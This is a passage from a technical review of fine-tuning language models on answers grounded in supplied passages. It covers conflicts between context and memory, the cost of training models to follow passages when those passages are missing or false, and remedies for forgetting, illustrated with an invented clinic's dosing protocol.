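Here SFT on conflicts achieves most of DPO's gain, even though DPO used 4,500 pairs for three epochs and SFT used 1,500 examples for two. On ConFiQA, DPO raised the same model's score from 58.6% to 96.4%. Much of what the model learns from DPO there therefore seems specific to ConFiQA's kind of question, and a clinic shouldn't expect a gain close to 38 points from training on it. The reinforcement learning result supports the argument about ordinary data, because the training raised the model's HotpotQA score by 12 points but hardly changed how often it followed a conflicting passage.

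Gupta and Gupta also found a direction in the network's internal activity, present before fine-tuning, that distinguishes following the passage from following memory. Adding it to the model before fine-tuning reproduced 35% of DPO's gain, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models removed much of what SFT or DPO had achieved. The model apparently already had the ability to follow a passage, and fine-tuning mostly made it use that ability more. That would explain why DPO achieved about 92% of its gain on ConFiQA in the first 160 of its 800 training steps. These results come from models of at most 7 billion parameters, and the automatic scoring agreed only moderately with a stronger model's judgements.

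Later methods try to act only where there is a conflict. In *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), a small classifier reads the model's internal state and flags statements that contradict its memory. Fine-tuning then adds a penalty when later tokens pay too little attention to the flagged text:

loss = (1 − λ) × usual SFT loss + λ × average of (1 − attention to flagged tokens)

On single-fact ConFiQA questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave exactly the passage's answer 91.7% of the time with this method, compared with 76.7% for Context-DPO and 49.0% with no training. The method also splits the passages into single statements and discards irrelevant ones, so the penalty accounts for only part of the improvement. Qwen3-8B scored 63.9% with Context-DPO and 64.2% with no training, but that training run probably did almost nothing, since the model's scores on every other test also stayed within 0.3 points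 of the untrained model's. Gupta and Gupta got large gains from DPO on all five models they tried.

Context-DPO could also teach a model to reject answers that match its memory instead of following the passage more closely, because the preferred response in each pair always contradicts the model's memory. Bi and colleagues found little change on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but its questions come without passages. Gupta and Gupta found that HotpotQA scores fell after DPO from 0.566 to 0.536 for Qwen2.5-3B and by 0.095 for Llama-3.2-3B, but not for the smallest model. *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that systematic differences between preferred and rejected responses can affect how a model uses its context.

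Adding a second example, with the unedited page and the preference reversed, would remove the shortcut. "10 mg a day" is then preferred over "20 mg a day" when the prompt contains the 10 mg page, and rejected in favor of it when the prompt contains the real protocol. The model can't satisfy both examples by always trusting its memory or always distrusting it. A model trained this way will still follow a page that is wrong, which is a danger whenever the search can return an outdated protocol.

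## The cost when passages are absent or false

A false passage can mislead a model trained to rely on supplied passages, and when the search returns nothing, the model may answer worse than it did before fine-tuning. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi, 2026) measured both effects in one experiment.

### Training with and without useful context

The study fine-tuned five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard exam-style benchmark. It trained separately on law, health, economics and psychology, and held back a fifth of each domain's questions for testing. For every question, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote eight sentences that support the right answer and eight that steer towards a wrong one. Each sentence counts as one document, so a full context is only about 200 tokens long.

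Every training prompt contained eight documents, of which 0, 4 or 8 came from the question's own domain and the rest from an unrelated one, such as law sentences beside a health question. All the training documents were supporting ones, and the loss covered only the answer. Another version trained on the questions without documents. At test time the models received eight supporting documents, eight conflicting ones or none. The table gives per cent accuracy averaged over the four domains, for three of the five sizes.

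| Model | Training | No context | Supporting | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | None | 23.4 | 60.7 | 15.3 |
| | Questions alone | 32.3 | 49.7 | 26.9 |
| | 0 of 8 relevant | 28.6 | 47.7 | 25.6 |
| | 4 of 8 relevant | 26.1 | 72.9 | 11.0 |
| | 8 of 8 relevant | 23.2 | 73.8 | 8.9 |
| 4B | None | 50.0 | 82.2 | 34.6 |
| | Questions alone | 55.8 | 81.3 | 40.0 |
| | 0 of 8 relevant | 54.4 | 81.2 | 39.0 |
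| | 4 of 8 relevant | 51.4 | 87.6 | 22.2 |
| | 8 of 8 relevant | 49.1 | 87.8 | 22.3 |
| 14B | None | 63.5 | 85.4 | 36.9 |
| | Questions alone | 64.1 | 86.6 | 43.4 |
| | 0 of 8 relevant | 64.7 | 86.3 | 43.0 |
| | 4 of 8 relevant | 62.3 | 89.8 | 30.2 |
| | 8 of 8 relevant | 58.4 | 89.8 | 28.5 |

Training the 14B model on eight relevant documents instead of eight irrelevant ones raised its score by 3.5 points when the test context was supporting, but lowered it by 6.3 points with no context and by 14.5 points with conflicting context. Uzunoglu and colleagues call this pattern "context addiction".

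Much of the no-context gap between models trained with documents and models trained on the questions alone exists because the former learned less, rather than because they forgot what they knew. Without context, the 0.6B and 4B models trained on eight relevant documents scored within a point of the untuned models, whereas training on the questions alone raised their scores by 8.9 and 5.8 points. The 14B model's score did fall, from 63.5% to 58.4%, a loss of about 30 correct answers on roughly 615 test questions. The 8B model's decline was small (57.6% to 55.9%) and not statistically significant.

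The health questions are the closest to the invented clinic. Training on eight relevant documents raised the 14B model's accuracy on these questions from 95.0% to 95.7% with supporting context, but lowered it from 36.9% to 24.8% with conflicting context. A model that already uses supporting context this accurately has little to gain from more training to follow its context, and it can become much easier to mislead.

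The model trained on eight relevant documents scored poorly without context, but the unfamiliar prompt format seems to explain very little of the drop. The model had never seen a prompt without documents, so Uzunoglu and colleagues also tested it with eight irrelevant documents in the prompt. The 14B model still scored only 58.2%, compared with 65.7% for the version trained on irrelevant documents and 62.1% for the version trained on a half-and-half mix, which had also seen irrelevant documents.

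### Why the weights may store less

Uzunoglu and colleagues explain the result in three steps. The first is a small theorem about how much a model needs to store. Let W be the weights, τ the task, and I(W; τ) the information that the weights hold about the task. For a context of size k, define

Iₖ(ρ) = the smallest I(W; τ) that keeps the average error at or below ρ

If a longer context of size m contains the shorter one, then

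Iₘ(ρ) ≤ Iₖ(ρ)

The proof is that a model given the longer context can ignore the extra text and do whatever the short-context model did, so extra context never requires the weights to store more. In the clinic example, a model without the protocol page must store the 20 mg rule to answer correctly, but a model with the page only needs to be able to read it. The theorem shows that the weights can store less, but it doesn't show that training will make them do so.

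The second step concerns which weights training changes. The network has attention layers and feed-forward layers. The feed-forward layers process each token separately, and earlier research links them to stored facts. Uzunoglu and colleagues compared the size of the gradients in the two kinds of layer. Compared with training on the questions alone, training with eight relevant documents in the prompt shifted the balance towards attention in all 20 combinations of model and domain, and the shift was significant in 19. Some of it could come from having any documents in the prompt, relevant or not.

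For the third step, they trained two versions of three of the smaller models on eight relevant documents, updating only the attention layers in one version and only the feed-forward layers in the other. The table shows how many points the attention-only version gained or lost relative to the feed-forward-only version.

| Model | No context | Supporting | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | −1.9 | +4.5 | −5.9 |
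| 1.7B | −1.9 | +9.0 | −10.0 |
| 4B | −2.9 | +2.2 | −12.0 |

This is the best causal evidence in the paper, because the training data were identical. It is stronger evidence about how readily a model follows its context than about how much it remembers, since the differences are large with conflicting context, but small with no context and significant there only for the 4B model.

Useful context does not always displace learning. Uzunoglu and colleagues also trained tiny models from scratch on four artificial tasks, varying the number of worked examples in the prompt. With more examples, the models became more dependent on them for bit and string operations, but not for digit arithmetic, and hardly at all for a simple cipher. Average gradients shrank only in the first two tasks, and the researchers take this as a sign that using the examples was easier than learning the rule. If that is right,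 the clinic should expect a strong effect, because copying a dose from a page is easy.

A similar cost appeared in pretraining. Researchers trained models of 20 to 750 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of books, split into windows of 512 to 32,768 tokens. Accuracy on closed-book questions peaked at a window of about 2,048 tokens and declined at longer ones. In a control with the two smallest models, the researchers filled the long windows with short chunks from different books. Language-modelling loss stayed flat, so window length alone doesn't explain the rise or the decline.

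### The same shift as a benefit

Storing fewer facts is a disadvantage when the facts are worth storing, but it could also be what makes grounded demonstrations safe. Gekhman and colleagues found that closed-book accuracy fell as a model memorised answers it hadn't known. If a passage in the prompt removes the pressure to memorise those answers, it may prevent that drop in accuracy.

That link is an inference, because Uzunoglu and colleagues measured multiple-choice accuracy rather than fabrication and didn't sort their training questions by whether the model already knew the answers. A direct test would repeat the known-and-unknown experiment with the source passage in every training prompt and check whether unknown facts still lowered closed-book accuracy.

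Lee, Yoon and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on 29,000 instruction examples in *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025), an earlier version of *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*. Placing relevant passages before the responses raised the model's average score on 11 question sets, tested with passages, from 52.9% to 59.2%. When they replaced the training data with synthetic facts that the model had never seen, the score was only 49.1%, and facts that contradicted the model's knowledge gave 53.6%. So unfamiliar facts did not make good grounded training data here, although the synthetic examples may also have differed from the originals in other ways.

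When tested without passages, the models trained with them did about as well as ordinary instruction-tuned models or worse. Lee and colleagues interpret this as gradual forgetting of knowledge that the training no longer used.

### Whether to follow a passage that looks false

Researchers disagree about whether following a false passage is a mistake. Lee and colleagues count among their method's main successes a rise from 54.1% to 75.1% on NQ Conflict, a benchmark designed to expose failures to use the context. Uzunoglu and colleagues treat a greater tendency to follow misleading context as a loss of robustness.

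Questions about drug doses show why both sides are partly right. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) used 249 dosage questions from UpToDate, a reference site for clinicians, and about 1,000 questions on other subjects. They multiplied the dose in each source page by factors from 0.1 to 10 and asked six models to answer from the altered page. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, which the source gives as 30 mg. GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. Its answers with different versions of the page are shown below.

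| Dose on the page | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|
| 3 mg | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | 20 mg |
| 30 mg (the original) | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | 45 mg |
| 300 mg | 20 mg |

The correct page fixed a wrong answer and the absurd doses had no effect, but the plausible overdose ended up in the answer. Across all subjects, when the model's memory was right and the page was wrong, GPT-4o followed the page 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%. When only the page was right, both followed it about 90% of the time, so Claude's greater resistance to errors didn't come from ignoring documents in general.

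Following passages is most justified when the model's memory is weak. GPT-4o answered 57.8% of the dosage questions correctly without a page and 86.3% with the correct one. A system that always repeats the page is right as often as its pages are, so it would beat GPT-4o's memory on these questions if more than 58% of the pages were correct. A public model has never seen a clinic's own rules, so almost any document collection would be more accurate than the model's memory for questions about them.

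The other side wants models to judge each passage. *To Trust or Not to Trust?* (2024) calls the goal "situated faithfulness" and defines it as

SF = ½ × (accuracy with true contexts + accuracy with false contexts)

A false context can't help a model answer, so the second term can't exceed the model's closed-book accuracy. The best possible score is ½ × (1 + closed-book accuracy). For GPT-4o on drug doses, this maximum is 78.9%. A model that knows none of a clinic's rules can score at most 50%, which it reaches by following every page.

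This seems to me the crux for grounded fine-tuning.

The clinic's 20 mg limit is correct, but it looks like a misprint because it is half the limit the model learned in earlier training. A model trained to discount passages that contradict what it learned earlier would reject the clinic's protocol in precisely the cases where the nurse needs it.

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) argue in *Task Matters* that the right behaviour depends on the task. They identified the answers each model gave consistently, then supplied passages that agreed or disagreed with those answers. In one task the model had to answer only from the passage, in another only from memory, and in others it had to report both views. On the memory task, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 89.2% with an agreeing passage to 33.7% with a plausible contradiction, but only to 71.8% with an implausible one. On the passage task, its accuracy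 was about 31 points lower with an implausible contradiction than with an agreeing passage. In both tasks, it drew on the wrong source despite explicit instructions.

The plausible contradictions in that study came from datasets whose questions have two or more acceptable answers, and an answer on the memory task counted as correct if it matched the model's own earlier answer. The 33.7% therefore measures how well the model kept to the source it was told to use, not how often it accepted a false statement.

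Newer models are easier to steer. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models a one-sentence false statement about each of 450 facts, mostly about films, books and other creative works. The table shows how often each model followed the statement. The last column covers a subset of 100 facts, with a prompt that warned of possible errors and told the model to use its own knowledge.

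| Model | Statement alone | After the model had given its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 |

When the prompt told them to use only the document, all five models followed it every time. After giving its own answer, Claude switched to the document's false one for 95.3% of obscure facts but only 71.7% of well-known ones. The near-total deference in the first column is less alarming because the models could answer only 40% to 62% of the questions on their own, so in many cases they had no correct answer to give up.

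When a system's documents are the authority, the sensible default is to follow the passage and attribute the claim to it. "The protocol gives a maximum of 20 mg a day" is a true statement about the protocol even if the protocol is wrong, and it shows the nurse where to check. A training response could also point out that a figure looks unusual, but that remark would come from the model's memory and needs the same check as any other answer from memory. The model will also miss some errors. *Rewired or Gated?* found that instruction-tuned models remain easy to persuade when a false fact comes in a coherent passage, and an outdated protocol is usually very coherent.

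### Losing the ability to follow instructions

Training on passages can also make a model worse at tasks that don't involve passages. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dancing in Chains*, fine-tuned Vicuna-7B, an early open chatbot, on question answering and summarisation from supplied texts. GPT-4's ratings of how well the model followed open-ended instructions fell by 37.9%. They fell partly because the model learned to write short answers, as responses in one training set averaged six tokens. But among answers of similar length before and after training, the ratings still fell by 22.0%.

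Training on general instructions also harmed a LLaMA-7B model that had already been trained on supplied texts, lowering its faithfulness score for summaries and full-sentence answers from 0.82 to 0.55. Doing the two kinds of training one after the other is therefore risky in either order.

Mixing the two kinds of data helped, and adding a further step, called RESET, helped more. In RESET, the model trained on the mixed data writes several responses to each prompt under different sampling settings. Automatic judges score them for instruction-following, faithfulness and task performance, and the best become new training data. With 8,000 such examples, faithfulness rose by up to 18.8% over plain mixing, while instruction-following held steady. A higher-quality set about a third of that size raised faithfulness by up to 31.3%.

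In a newer and more reassuring measurement, Lee and colleagues found almost no difference on eight general benchmarks between models trained with passages and without them (68.4 against 68.2). But those benchmarks mostly test common sense and science knowledge, not open-ended instructions, and both models learned from the same broad instruction data. The 2024 experiment's narrow range of tasks and terse answers may have done more harm than its passages. A clinic that trains a model only on dosing questions would be closer to that experiment.

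*SelfAug* (2025) attributes this forgetting to drift in the model's predictions during fine-tuning for RAG, and adds a loss term that penalizes it. One of its baselines has the model rewrite the training responses in its own words and keeps the rewrites that are still correct. This method would suit grounded demonstrations, provided someone checks the rewritten claims against the passages again.

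### Reducing the cost of missing passages

The easiest remedy in the Uzunoglu experiment was to mix irrelevant documents with the relevant ones. Replacing four of eight relevant documents with irrelevant ones left the 14B model's accuracy with supporting context at 89.8% and raised its accuracy without context by 3.9 points. Across all five model sizes, accuracy without context rose by 0.5 to 3.9 points, and accuracy with supporting context never fell by more than a point. Grounded demonstrations that already include distractors should provide some of this benefit without further changes.

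Another option is to switch models when there are no passages. Lee and colleagues suggest switching between a model trained with passages and one trained without them, or between adapters, which are small sets of added weights that software can turn on and off. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained adapters, so turning one off restores the original model. For their 14B model, that would raise accuracy without passages from 58.4% back to 63.5%. Switching doesn't help when passages are false, and the software has to detect reliably when the search found nothing useful.

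An obvious idea is to add closed-book examples to the training data, limited to facts the model already knows. None of the experiments above tested this mixture, and the nearest evidence is indirect. Zucchet and colleagues partly restored forgotten facts by replaying old examples, and in *RA-DIT*, training on retrieved passages of mixed quality improved the model's accuracy when it answered without passages. The closed-book prompts should look clearly different from prompts with insufficient passages, or they could undo the training to abstain.

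According to Lee and colleagues, computing the loss on the passages as well as the response also preserves more knowledge, but the resulting model uses its passages less well. That makes it a poor choice for a clinic whose rules change.

### Reducing the cost of false passages

Wu, Wu and Zou tried a correction that needs no training. The system answers once with the passage and once without, then keeps the answer with the higher average token probability. Because answers given with a passage nearly always have high probabilities, a second version instead compares each answer's percentile among other answers produced the same way, with or without a passage.

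| Model | Correction | Accuracy | Wrong, though memory was right | Wrong, though the passage was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 61.5 | 30.4 | 2.1 |
| | Probability | 69.3 | 19.4 | 4.3 |
| | Percentile | 75.4 | 10.7 | 8.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 50.0 | 26.4 | 2.1 |
| | Probability | 55.6 | 23.5 | 4.6 |
| | Percentile | 64.9 | 11.1 | 18.8 |

These scores apply to an even mix of conflicts where only the model's memory is right and conflicts where only the passage is right. The percentile correction looks excellent on that mix, but few document collections are wrong that often. Doubling the published figures gives the error rate for each kind of conflict. For GPT-4o, the correction prevents about 39 errors per 100 conflicts with a false passage and causes about 13 per 100 with a true one, so it reduces total errors only if more than about a quarter of the conflicts involve a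 false passage. For Llama-3-8B, the threshold is just over half.

The invented clinic would probably fall below either threshold. Its model gives 40 mg a probability of 0.7 without the page and 20 mg a probability of 0.95 with it, so the plain comparison keeps the right answer, 20 mg. But if most answers given with a passage score above 0.95, the percentile version could rank the 20 mg answer lower and switch to 40 mg.

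Giving models more documents made them less likely to copy a false one. When Wu, Wu and Zou added four related documents to the altered one, GPT-4o followed the false document in 38.3% of the cases where its memory was right, down from 58.2% in the matching single-document test. The rate at which it followed a correct document fell only slightly, from 90.3% to 86.8%. Claude Opus improved less on false documents, following them 23.7% of the time instead of 28.7%, and its rate of following correct ones fell further, from 90.1% to 77.8%.

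Training can directly target whether a model answers from memory or from the supplied context. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) uses reinforcement learning with three goals: answer correctly from memory when there is no context, answer correctly from the context when there is one, and fall back on correct memory when the context misleads. The third goal suits general knowledge. For local rules, the training data would have to include many correct passages that contradict the model's memory, or the model could learn to fall back on memory too often.

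A system could also use a model's confidence to decide when to look for more evidence. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, fine-tune a model so that its confidence before answering matches how often it is right with the evidence at hand. This cut the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, by up to 60% on clinical diagnosis and multi-hop questions. Their work concerns incomplete evidence, however, and a model given a complete but outdated protocol could still answer confidently.

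When several passages disagree, a model can tell that some of them may be wrong without relying on its memory. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, found that about 25% of unambiguous questions led to conflicting answers in Google's top results. They used human-written explanations to fine-tune models to explain their choice of answer. For Phi-3-Medium, this raised exact-match accuracy from 52.6% with a few worked examples in the prompt to 54.7%, or about 17 more questions out of 813. The people who wrote the explanations most often chose the answer that the most sources supported, and they seldom went by date. At the clinic, a model with that habit would follow three old copies of the protocol instead of the current one.

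## Comparing grounded fine-tuning with other remedies

A remedy that takes fewer resources may be a better choice than grounded fine-tuning. A team can leave the model unchanged and supply passages only when someone asks a question, or it can keep closed-book training and limit the damage from unfamiliar facts.

### Retrieval without fine-tuning

Putting the document in the prompt of an untuned model avoids the forgetting that fine-tuning can cause, and a clinic that changes its protocol only has to replace the page. *New News* (Park, Zhang and Tanaka, 2025) compared this approach with closed-book training on 75 invented news items. One item defines the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y, and the model must then find the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. Untuned Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters did well when the prompt contained the news, but the same models did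 poorly after fine-tuning on the news item alone. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters struggled even with the news in the prompt.

For new facts, retrieval easily beats plain closed-book training. It is harder to tell how much grounded fine-tuning adds to retrieval. RAFT's biggest gains were over a 2023 model that mostly failed to answer in the right form. The table shows results, in percentages, from comparisons on newer models, all with passages in the prompt at test time.

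| Study | Model | Test | Untuned | Fine-tuned with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uzunoglu and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B | Exam questions, supporting sentences only | 60.7 | 73.8 |
| | Qwen3-4B | Same | 82.2 | 87.8 |
| | Qwen3-14B | Same | 85.4 | 89.8 |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | QASPER, source document supplied | 49.0 | 50.2 |
| Zhao, Zhu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | QASPER, search results with the evidence | 78.8 | 62.3 |
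| Kachuee and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B | 12 benchmarks, correct minus hallucinated | 78.4 | 80.9 |
| Hwang and colleagues | Gemma 4 31B | Reactor operator exams | 62.3 | 77.5 |

The gain on exam questions shrinks from 13 points to 4 as the Qwen3 models grow. Gemma gained 15 points, but it gained slightly more from closed-book training, so practice with exam questions explains the gain better than practice with passages does. The 16-point loss on QASPER came with a 25-point rise in proper refusals, a tradeoff some teams would accept. None of these comparisons includes a leading commercial model. My guess is that such models would gain even less accuracy, because they already use supplied text well.

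Fine-tuning and a few worked examples in the prompt can also both teach an expert's style. In the financial rulebook study by Deußer and colleagues, three worked examples raised Qwen2.5-7B's score as much as fine-tuning did. The invented clinic should first try putting a few of the pharmacist's answers in the prompt. Fine-tuning is worth doing if the model still makes a mistake that matters, such as copying 40 mg from the page on healthy adults.

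### Removing what the model does not know

Some systems can't search documents because they run offline or have no usable collection. Their developers have to use closed-book training, and the obvious precaution is to remove unfamiliar facts from the training responses.

In Recall Rewrite, Becker and colleagues ask the base model five questions about each claim, twice each. They count the claim as known if at least two questions get a supporting answer and at most two get a contradicting one. A stronger model then rewrites the response without the unknown claims. The table compares Recall Rewrite on Qwen3-4B with FLAME's approach, which trains the model on its own answers, and with UNIT-cut, the filter from Wu, Ni and colleagues that drops claims the model gives a low probability. WildHalu's prompts are about real-world entities, roughly half of which have no Wikipedia page. Both tests have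 500 prompts.

| Training responses | WildHalu: true claims / share true / refusals | Biographies: true claims / share true / refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8,059 / 76.6% / 2 | 5,061 / 36.0% / 4 |
| Model's own (FLAME) | 7,882 / 73.0% / 6 | 5,066 / 34.0% / 6 |
| UNIT-cut | 8,111 / 81.2% / 0 | 5,043 / 45.1% / 3 |
| Recall Rewrite | 6,157 / 84.2% / 55 | 2,561 / 56.2% / 252 |

Recall Rewrite produces the most truthful model, but it refuses to write half the biographies and makes half as many true claims. UNIT-cut looks like the better choice for a general assistant because it raised the share of true claims in biographies by 9 percentage points while losing almost none of the true ones.

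Filtering also has a less visible drawback. When Kaplan and colleagues trained a model only on facts it knew well, it retained its other well-known facts, but its accuracy on facts it could recall only occasionally fell from roughly 16% to 4 or 5%. They suggest that such training favours a kind of recall that works only for firmly stored facts.

Training on half-known facts doesn't avoid forgetting either. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-7B only on facts it sometimes got right. Of the 34,426 facts it had always got right, 21% fell into a lower category. The figure for LLaMA3-8B was 14%. Some of this is noise, since facts also change category when the same model is tested twice. Their remedy is a second round of training that adds facts the model has since half learned and replays some it already knew well.

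### Putting known facts last

Filters also miss some examples, and these can do more harm than you would expect from their number. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the biographies of 2,000 of them, then fine-tuned it on questions about 1,000 of those. They tested it on the other 1,000 people whose biographies it had learned.

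Four further runs replaced the questions about one attribute with questions about people absent from the model's earlier training data. Average accuracy on that attribute fell from 54.2% to 23.3%, while the other three attributes barely changed. Accuracy on real Wikidata questions fell from 19.9% to 18.1%. A single epoch caused most of this damage, so stopping early would not have helped. Using a larger model did not prevent the loss either, as Qwen2.5-32B lost about three quarters of its accuracy on the affected attribute.

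The damage was milder when the training data still included some known examples of the same attribute. A small category of only unfamiliar facts, such as a clinic's dosing rules, can therefore do more damage than a larger one that mixes familiar and unfamiliar facts.

Dang and colleagues propose KnownPatch, which changes only the order of the training data. The model trains first on unfamiliar facts and last on a small set of already known facts, which makes up 5%, 10% or 20% of the data. Compared with shuffled data, a 5% patch recovered a substantial part of the lost accuracy, and a 20% patch came close to the accuracy of training on known facts alone. Accuracy improved even on an attribute that the patch left out.

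Patching with facts the model already knows is much easier than filtering, since a team needs to find only some facts that the model clearly knows. But the main results cover facts the model knew before fine-tuning, so they don't show how many of the new facts the model retains after the patch. Patching may also work poorly with grounded training. Goyal and colleagues found that examples a model can answer without its passages make it rely less on those passages, and a patch consists entirely of facts the model can recall.

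### Self-distillation and frozen weights

Kaplan and colleagues tried to stop the forgetting without removing or reordering training examples. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it could already recall reliably and 8,000 it couldn't recall, then tested it on other facts it had recalled reliably before fine-tuning.

In self-distillation, an earlier copy of the model acts as a teacher. They train the model on known facts for one epoch, so that it learns the question format, and freeze a copy. Training then continues on all the facts with the loss

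total loss = next-token loss + λ × KL(teacher, student)

The KL term measures how far the student's probabilities for each token have moved from the teacher's, and λ, here 1, sets the term's weight in the loss. The model can still learn the new answers, but every other change in its predictions increases the loss.

Freezing is a cruder remedy, in which training updates the attention layers but leaves the feed-forward layers unchanged. The table gives accuracy in per cent. It includes LoRA, the most common way to train adapters, because many teams use it by default.

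| Training | New facts learned | Other known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| LoRA, best setting | 94.8 | 83.4 |
| Self-distillation | 93.4 | 90.8 |
| Attention layers only | 1.0 | 93.1 |
| Standard SFT, known facts only | Not applicable | 95.8 |

Self-distillation preserves nearly all of what the model already knew. The model learns almost as many new facts as with standard SFT, and its accuracy falls about 2 points from its peak instead of 15. On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on other known facts ended at about 95%, compared with 85% or 86% for standard SFT. However, self-distillation requires running a second model during training, and the learned facts stay in the weights after they go out of date.

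Both remedies also worked on 15,000 Alpaca examples whose facts had not been sorted beforehand. Accuracy on known facts ended at 79.5% with standard SFT, 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% with frozen feed-forward layers. The test had only 229 questions, so self-distillation's lead over standard SFT is about 13 questions and the gap between the two remedies is about two. Freezing slightly lowered answer quality. A judge preferred the frozen model's answers 47.2% of the time, against 50.5% for standard SFT.

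I would be careful about combining freezing with grounded demonstrations. The two seem compatible, because a model that takes its answers from a supplied document doesn't need to store them. But in the experiment by Uzunoglu and colleagues, attention-only training made models easier to mislead with false documents. The paper by Kaplan and colleagues is also inconsistent. According to one appendix, updating all the attention weights together is not enough to prevent forgetting, but the table in the next appendix shows that it is.

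### Why new facts damage old ones

To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model invented places. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question, the possible countries and the training were the same for both. After a million new places, the model's accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points with the name-like places and by at most 4 points with the identifiers.

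They then made intermediate kinds of names by replacing one or two pieces with random ones. For each kind, they measured how similar the untrained model's internal representation was to its representation of real cities, where 1 means the two point in the same direction.

| 10,000 invented places | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
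| Name-like, two pieces random | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Name-like, one piece random | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

If the model were running out of capacity, or had learned a general habit of answering without knowing, the identifiers should have done as much damage as the names. They did less, which is a serious problem for the habit explanation, at least for facts the model used to know. The experiment did not test how the model answers questions about places that don't exist, which is closer to Schulman's concern.

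The place-name experiment is also relevant to KnownPatch. Dang and colleagues found that models trained on unfamiliar facts paid less attention to the person's name in a question, and that the damage spread most to questions with similar wording. But the wording in the place-name experiment was identical throughout and the identifiers did almost no harm, so similar wording can't be enough by itself for the damage to spread.

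Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model of memory. Each subject has a vector k (its key), each answer has a vector u, and the memory is a matrix that maps keys to answers. One training step on a new fact, with key k and answer u, changes the matrix by

ΔW = η (u − ū) kᵀ

where η is the learning rate and ū is the average of all the answer vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them. For some other subject with key k′, the score of any answer y then changes by

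η × [u_y · (u − ū)] × (k · k′)

The bracket sets the size of the update, and k · k′, the overlap between the keys, determines which other entities it affects. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also shifts its answer for Milan towards Greece, because the two keys overlap. Training on an identifier produces an equally large update but affects little else, because few other keys overlap with its key.

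### What this predicts for a source in the prompt

If the answer vectors are perpendicular and have length one, the formula gives a push towards the correct answer that is proportional to 1 − P(answer). The push should therefore be weaker when a passage in the prompt makes that answer more likely, though the paper doesn't test such prompts. The clinic's model gives "20 mg" a probability of 0.1 without the protocol page and 0.95 with it, so 1 − P(answer) falls from 0.9 to 0.05 and the push is 18 times weaker in the grounded case. The model's answers for similar drugs should drift towards 20 mg correspondingly less.

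The advantage is smaller over a whole training run, because the closed-book push also fades as the model learns. Suppose training continues until the probability reaches 0.99, and 20 mg has only one alternative. The total push is then proportional to the change in the log-odds, ln(P / (1 − P)). The log-odds have to rise by 6.8 without the page and by 1.7 with it, so the total push is about 4 times larger without the page.

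These toy numbers assume that the page leaves the drug's key unchanged and that both kinds of training write to the same memory. In practice, a model with the page can also raise the answer's probability by reading the page more carefully, which may leave stored facts unchanged.

The protection from grounded fine-tuning should therefore disappear when the prompt lacks the answer, so RAFT's examples that pair irrelevant passages with the expert answer should do as much damage as closed-book examples. The protection should also matter most for subjects that resemble things the model already knows, such as drugs. Closed-book training might do little harm when a manufacturer teaches a model arbitrary part numbers.

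### The missing experiment

Rerunning the known-and-unknown experiment with source passages in the training prompts would test this directly. Both the closed-book and the grounded model would also need some closed-book training questions about known facts, so that both are trained on the test format. Adding test questions about nonexistent people or places would help distinguish a habit of guessing from forgetting known facts. A limited search found no published experiment of this kind.

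The closest result comes from Park and colleagues. In their best closed-book method, a model writes questions about a news item, answers them with the news in its prompt, and then trains on the questions and answers alone. With about a thousand conversations per item, the larger models came close to the accuracy they had with the news in their prompt in mathematics and coding, but not in other subjects. When the researchers put the news back as an earlier exchange in each training conversation, models of every size learned almost nothing about it. This is probably for the reason given by the formula above. The answer is easy to predict when the news is in the context, so there is little to learn from it.

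That supports one half of the case for grounded training, that a source in the prompt keeps the fact out of the weights. The freezing experiments support the other half, because the models that stored few new facts also forgot few old ones. Together, these findings make it likely that grounded demonstrations cause much less of this kind of forgetting. But Park and colleagues tested only the news items themselves, and in their data the assistant states the news, whereas a grounded demonstration supplies it as a document.

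*Contrast Matters* (2026) adds some weaker support, though it tested prompts containing solved examples rather than documents. Models trained with prompts full of examples similar to the target learned least in their weights and were more likely to copy labels from the prompt.

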